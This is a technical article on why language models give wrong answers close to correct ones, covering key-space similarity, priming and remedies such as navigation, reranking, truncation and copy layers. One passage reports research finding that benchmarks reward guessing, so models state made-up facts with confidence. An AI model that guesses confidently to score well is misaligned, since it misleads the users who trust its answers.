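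It did test two remedies. One rewrites the text so that the word is less surprising. For instance, a sentence saying that ripe bananas are vermilion would first describe them as bright red-orange. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50% in small Gemma and Llama models. The other remedy lets training run as usual, then cancels the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, and the model still retained most of what it had learned. Nobody has explained why cancelling the largest changes reduces priming so much more than it reduces learning.

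### Guessing without similar keys

Many hallucinations have a simpler cause: the model never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They prove that such errors follow from ordinary pretraining, even on text with no mistakes in it. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. This share is a good estimate of how often a birthday the model has never seen will come up. A model that imitates its training text will state a birthday in those cases too, although it has no pattern to work it out from. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things are true.

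The proof does not use tokens, softmax or vocabulary keys, and it would also apply to a model whose keys were all far apart. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model's design can add further errors, so similar keys could still do this.

They also reprint a result that suggests similar keys needn't cause mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters A, B, C and D were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. If capital letters have similar keys in GPT-4, as they do in Llama 3, the model had learned to produce queries that separate them. But answer letters are very common in training data, and the model may have had less training in separating the first letters of animals' names.

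Developers then train and select models using tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know". A model that is 95% sure would average 0.5 and should answer.

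This account explains why models make up facts they never learned and why later training doesn't stop them, but not why a model that knew where Milan is would forget it after training on text about Bergadena. Interference between similar subjects is the better-supported explanation for that forgetting, and the main alternative is a learned habit of guessing.

No published study appears to have traced any share of language models' false statements to similar vocabulary keys. Estimating that share would require checking whether the wrong answers a model starts giving after fine-tuning have keys closer to the trained answer's key than equally plausible alternatives do.

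The evidence is also missing for the newest models. Kaplan's team published in 2026 but used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. Dang's team included Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Neither study examined a leading commercial model, which would be difficult for outside researchers because the developers don't publish their models' keys.

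## Ways to reduce the spread

Self-distillation, which protected old facts during fine-tuning, limits how far a model's predictions move, regardless of the cause. The remedies below instead act on specific parts of the mechanism: the query, the ranking, the keys or the training signal. Researchers have tested several of them, but no published test appears to have measured whether they reduce how much a wrong neighbour gains from a training step.

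### Listing the answers already found

The main remedy that Peng and colleagues tested, in-context navigation, works on a finished model. It adds the answers found so far to the prompt and asks for another, which should move the query away from the keys already explored. To collect 50 first tokens for a request such as "Please show me some scientists", the procedure is:

1. The model reads the request and the start of a numbered list, and computes a query.
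2. From the five highest-ranked first tokens not yet used, the model completes five answers.
3. These answers go into the list, and the model computes a new query.
4. The last two steps repeat until ten queries have supplied five tokens each.

In the toy model, suppose that adding "Panda" to the list moves the query from (1, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.6), away from the key of "P". The logit of "P" falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and that of its neighbour "Q" falls from 1.72 to 0.92. The logit of "Sk" stays at 1.2, so "Sk" now ranks first.

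For the comparison below, Peng and colleagues completed all 50 tokens again from the original prompt, without the list, so the results reflect only the choice of first tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the tokens come from one query, ten rephrasings of the request, or navigation.

| Category | One query | Ten rephrasings | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 62.40% | 62.80% | 76.40% |
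| Foods | 76.40% | 76.80% | 91.20% |
| Companies | 82.80% | 81.60% | 94.40% |
| Diseases | 77.20% | 76.80% | 78.80% |
| Astronomical objects | 72.80% | 74.00% | 68.40% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.3% | 75.8% | 83.3% |

Navigation did better than a single query in every category except astronomical objects. One of the five requests in that category was for planets, and the Solar System has only eight. A method that avoids earlier answers may soon run out of correct ones, whereas a single query can reach "Mars" from several first tokens and have it counted as correct each time.

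The gains were much smaller on three sets of maths problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. Navigation raised accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K, 0.9 on SVAMP and 1.6 on AQuA, compared with starting the solutions from the four top-ranked tokens. The AQuA gain amounts to four questions out of 254. The small gains fit Kim and No's finding that the first token of a solution has little effect on whether the solution is right.

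Navigation also takes more computation. For short answers the extra work is modest, since both methods complete 50 answers and navigation only adds nine longer prompts to read. But the rounds have to run one after another, and the prompt grows quickly if the answers are whole solutions.

The model's own mistakes can also cause further errors. When Peng and colleagues kept the list in the prompt while completing the answers, the score rose by 5.5 points for sports leagues but fell by 3.9 for astronomical objects. They attribute such falls to wrong answers in the list.

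Navigation doesn't change the model's weights, so the plain question still produces the original ranking, and the effects of fine-tuning would still spread to neighbouring tokens.

### Does its success confirm the key-space explanation?

Peng and colleagues found that navigation moves the query further than rephrasing does, both from its starting point and from the keys of the original top ten tokens. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because any model that follows an instruction not to repeat "Panda" is likely to show the same movement. The keys are fixed, so the model can lower the score of "P" only by lowering the query's dot product with that token's key.

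Listing answers also works where nobody has measured keys. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of how varied a model's answers are, compared several ways of asking for variety. Showing models their earlier answers and asking for a different one worked best, and made three models' answers roughly as varied as those of human writers. Paraphrasing the request barely helped.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how two models, one of them Llama 3 8B Instruct, list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. They multiplied each layer's output by the vocabulary keys to see which tokens it favoured. At every step, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given. From layer 28 of 32, the attention layers then lowered the scores of the earlier answers. Those answers also helped the model to recall new ones,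 so a list might improve accuracy by making the topic clearer, even if the keys play no part.

The two accounts are compatible. If a late layer lowers "P" by changing the query, "Q" should usually fall too, because its key is similar. But Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the right answers, and did not track incorrect tokens with similar keys.

If navigation works by escaping clusters, it should help most where tokens in the top clusters are least accurate compared with the others. The published figures give a mixed picture:

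- Across the 12 categories for Llama 3 8B, the correlation between this accuracy gap and the gain in precision is about −0.4. Astronomical objects, with the widest gap, got worse. Without them, the correlation is about +0.4. With so few categories, neither figure is clearly different from zero.
- Across models, the gains do follow the gaps. Llama 3 70B has a gap of about 20 points, Llama 3 8B about 8 and OLMo about 5. On the three categories tested with all of them, navigation raised a score that gives more weight to early answers by about 15, 7 and 5 points respectively. But three models are very few, and the largest may simply be better at naming something new when asked.

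Navigation helps a model find more right answers, but this doesn't show that similar keys were the obstacle. A better test would be to check which tokens drop down the ranking once "Panda" is in the list. If they are mostly neighbours of "P", and mostly wrong, that would support the key-space explanation.

### Reranking by cluster

Peng and colleagues also tried correcting the ranking directly, with a single query. Their rule adds each token's rank within its cluster to its overall rank, then sorts the tokens by the sum. For five tokens in clusters 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, it works like this:

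| Original rank | Cluster | Rank within cluster | Sum | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The third token from cluster 1 drops below the first from cluster 2. Across the 12 categories, the rule raised average precision from 76.3% to 77.1%, a gain of less than half a correct answer per 50. Precision rose in nine categories, stayed the same for TV channels, and fell slightly for cities and creatures.

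This small gain is more direct evidence about clusters than the large gain from navigation, because the rule uses only the original ranking and the clusters. The small gain suggests that crowding by neighbours explains only a small part of navigation's gain. A better rule might gain more, since this one penalises "Venus" for resembling "Mars" just as it penalises "Q" for resembling "P".

### Using the keys to exclude tokens

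Most systems that sample their answers first exclude the least likely tokens, usually by setting a threshold. A threshold cannot exclude "Q" and keep "Sk" if "Q" is more probable. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, propose basis-aware truncation, which can exclude a token and keep a less likely one.

Under the formula for a training step, training stops moving the query when the average key under the model's probabilities equals the average key under the true probabilities. If the model has reached that point, the true probabilities must be among those that give the same average key. The method also assumes that no true probability exceeds the model's own by more than a chosen factor. It keeps a token only if every set of probabilities that meets both conditions gives that token a probability above zero.

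In the toy example with "X", the keys are (2, 0) for "P", (1, 1) for "X" and (0, 2) for "Sk", so the query (1, 1) makes all three equally likely. The chosen factor here is 1.9.

| Possible true probabilities | P | X | Sk | Average key | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (1, 1) | None |
| Without "X" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | (1, 1) | 1.5 times |
| Without "P" or "Sk" | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 3 times |

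The second row is allowed, so "X" may have a true probability of zero and the method excludes it. The third row exceeds the limit, so the method keeps "P" and "Sk". "X" may score well only because its key lies between the keys of two correct answers.

This reasoning covers errors that are unavoidable given the keys. It fails if the model could have produced a better query but training didn't find it, because the average keys then needn't match. That is a serious limitation here, since a lack of dimensions doesn't seem to be the main reason for wrong neighbours.

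Checking one token means solving a large set of equations and inequalities, which took over a minute. An approximation that uses about 20 directions of the key space reduces this to about a second. Most likely tokens don't need the check, so the average time is about 0.1 seconds per token.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on four sizes of GPT-2. When the settings allowed only a few tokens, it made the text more similar to human writing than a comparable threshold did at every size. Human judges preferred it 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another. The tests didn't measure factual accuracy.

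### More than one query

Other remedies change the model's output layer. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), the paper in which Yang and colleagues described the limit of that name, proposes a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several queries, h₁ to h_K, turns each into probabilities with the same keys, and takes a weighted average:

p_v = Σ_k π_k exp(w_v · h_k) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h_k)

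The weights π_k add up to one and depend on the context. In the example with "X", no single query can rank "Panda" and "Skunk" first and second. But mixing two queries, (2, 0) and (0, 2), with equal weights gives "P" and "Sk" a probability of 44% each and "X" only 12%.

A mixture is less useful against a close neighbour such as "Q", because every query still uses the same keys.

A mixture also has to score the whole vocabulary several times. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by using separate queries for separate groups of tokens. One query scores words already in the text, others score the top 20 or top 100 candidates, and another scores the rest. The model can then place its query for the likely words without affecting the scores of unlikely ones. But if "P" and "Q" are both in the top 20, the same query scores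 them both, and their keys are still just as similar.

### Keys that depend on the context

A more direct remedy would give "Q" a different key when the topic is animals. Peng and colleagues propose an extra layer that adjusts the keys to each context, but haven't tested it. They note that adjusting the keys of the whole vocabulary for each generated token would take a lot of computation.

Chang and colleagues tested a cheaper version, based on an older design called a pointer network. It computes new keys only for words already in the text, from the model's internal vectors at the places where they occur. They compared the methods by perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. For the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the results were:

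| Output layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.08 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 23.82 |
| New keys for words in the text | 23.66 |
| Separate query for words in the text, same keys | 23.56 |
| Combination, with separate queries for top candidates | 23.42 |

In this test, changing the keys did no better than adding a query and leaving the keys unchanged, so much of the benefit came from the extra query.

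Chang and colleagues also used an automatic score, factCC, to check whether summaries agreed with their source articles. With their combined method, T5-Small's score rose from 0.462 to 0.481 on one set of news articles and from 0.254 to 0.273 on another. The larger BART-Large's score rose from 0.495 to 0.500 on the first set but fell from 0.263 to 0.248 on the second. A model can write a summary that agrees with its article and still be wrong about many other facts, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models recall facts.

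Peng and colleagues' other untested proposal is a reranker that would rescore each top-ranked token in its context. The model could then score "Q" as the start of an animal's name before it selects that token. However, a single letter gives the reranker little information to use.

Chang and colleagues had already built a similar reranker for GPT-2, which adds the 100 most likely words to the context before making the final prediction. In a short training run, it lowered perplexity from 29.33 to 28.89, while their combined method reached 28.46. Adding the reranker to the combined method lowered perplexity by only another 0.06, and the reranker made training at least ten times slower. They didn't report its factual accuracy.

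Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, return to pointers and build them in from the start of training. Alongside the ordinary output layer, a second one scores positions in the text instead of vocabulary tokens. Its keys come from the model's internal vectors at those positions, so the same word can have different keys in different places. The model mixes the two predictions:

p_v = (1 − λ) × p_v from the ordinary layer + λ × p_v from copying

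The ordinary layer first estimates the probability that the next token should be a copy. The copying layer can then lower λ if it finds nothing suitable to copy.

Models with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 times as fast. After fine-tuning, they averaged 26.4% on mathematics, coding and following instructions, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary models. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on science questions, with 89.2% compared with the ordinary models' 88.2% on one set and 68.1% compared with 68.4% on another.

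Copying helps directly only when the right token is already in the text. A request for black and white animals doesn't contain "Skunk", so the model must still select it using the fixed keys. Godey and Artzi found that their models also predicted other tokens better, but they didn't test whether wrong neighbours became less common.

### Repairing the training signal

Before they designed the copying layer, Godey and Artzi tried three ways to preserve more of the training signal that the output layer discards:

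- They pushed the key matrix toward orthogonality, which stops a few directions from dominating the scores.
- They added a penalty when the change in logits pointed away from the change that would lower the loss fastest.
- They used feedback alignment, a method that sends errors back through a separate matrix instead of the one that produced the scores.

All three slowed training, but these were preliminary experiments, so a better version of one of them might still work. Chang and colleagues warn that spreading the keys out can also destroy useful similarities, such as the one between "Nissan" and "Toyota".

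Godey and Artzi also argue that richer output functions, including mixtures of softmaxes, can't remove the limit. If the final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, small changes to them can move the logits in at most 4,096 independent directions, whatever function connects the two. The signal that returns to the hidden state therefore also has at most 4,096 dimensions. A different function might make those directions more useful, but that wasn't the goal of the earlier designs.

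The copying layer partly avoids the limit because it scores only the positions so far in the text, which are far fewer than the tokens in a vocabulary. Early in a text, it kept up to 85% of its gradient's length, while the ordinary layer kept less than 1%. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the extra training signal helps the model learn, but it doesn't show that the model's statements become more accurate.

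### Training on several correct answers

A developer can also change the training data instead of the model's design. In the toy model, a training step on "P" alone raises "Q", but a step on "P" and "Sk" together lowers it, so training on several correct answers at once might reduce the spread to wrong neighbours.

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, tested this kind of training for a different purpose, to make models choose more evenly among valid answers. Their loss averages over all the answers y in a target set, weighted by how often each should occur:

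loss = −Σ_y p*(y) ln p(y)

In 1,000 attempts at a random name, Llama-2-13B produced 129 different names before fine-tuning and 490 after fine-tuning on 200 first names from American birth records. Most of the fine-tuned model's outputs weren't among the 200 training names, so the gains had spread to other names.

The effect also carried over to other kinds of requests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on five tasks, such as picking a random fruit or a date in June, and tested them on a sixth. The answers became more varied on every task, even when that task wasn't in the training data.

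These tests measured variety rather than the probability of wrong answers, and didn't examine the keys. They show that training on many right answers can help a model produce others, but not that it makes related wrong answers less likely, since a model that spreads its probability more widely could produce more right and wrong answers.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) uses a model's own attempts in a similar way. The model attempts a problem several times in succession, and the researchers then fine-tune it on each attempt with the earlier ones removed from the prompt. This resembles in-context navigation, except that fine-tuning builds the variety into the model's weights. With 200 attempts, the fine-tuned models solved 244 of 600 problems that the original models had failed to solve with the same number.

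The method suits mathematics and programming, where software can check each attempt and one success is enough. Someone who asks for a list of scientists usually has no such checker and would see the extra wrong answers along with the right ones.

A direct test would fine-tune three copies of a model for the same number of steps. The first would be trained on one correct answer per request, the second on several correct answers whose first tokens are in the same key-space cluster, and the third on several whose first tokens are in different clusters. If similar keys drive the spread, the probability of wrong neighbouring tokens should rise least in the third copy. No one appears to have published such a test.
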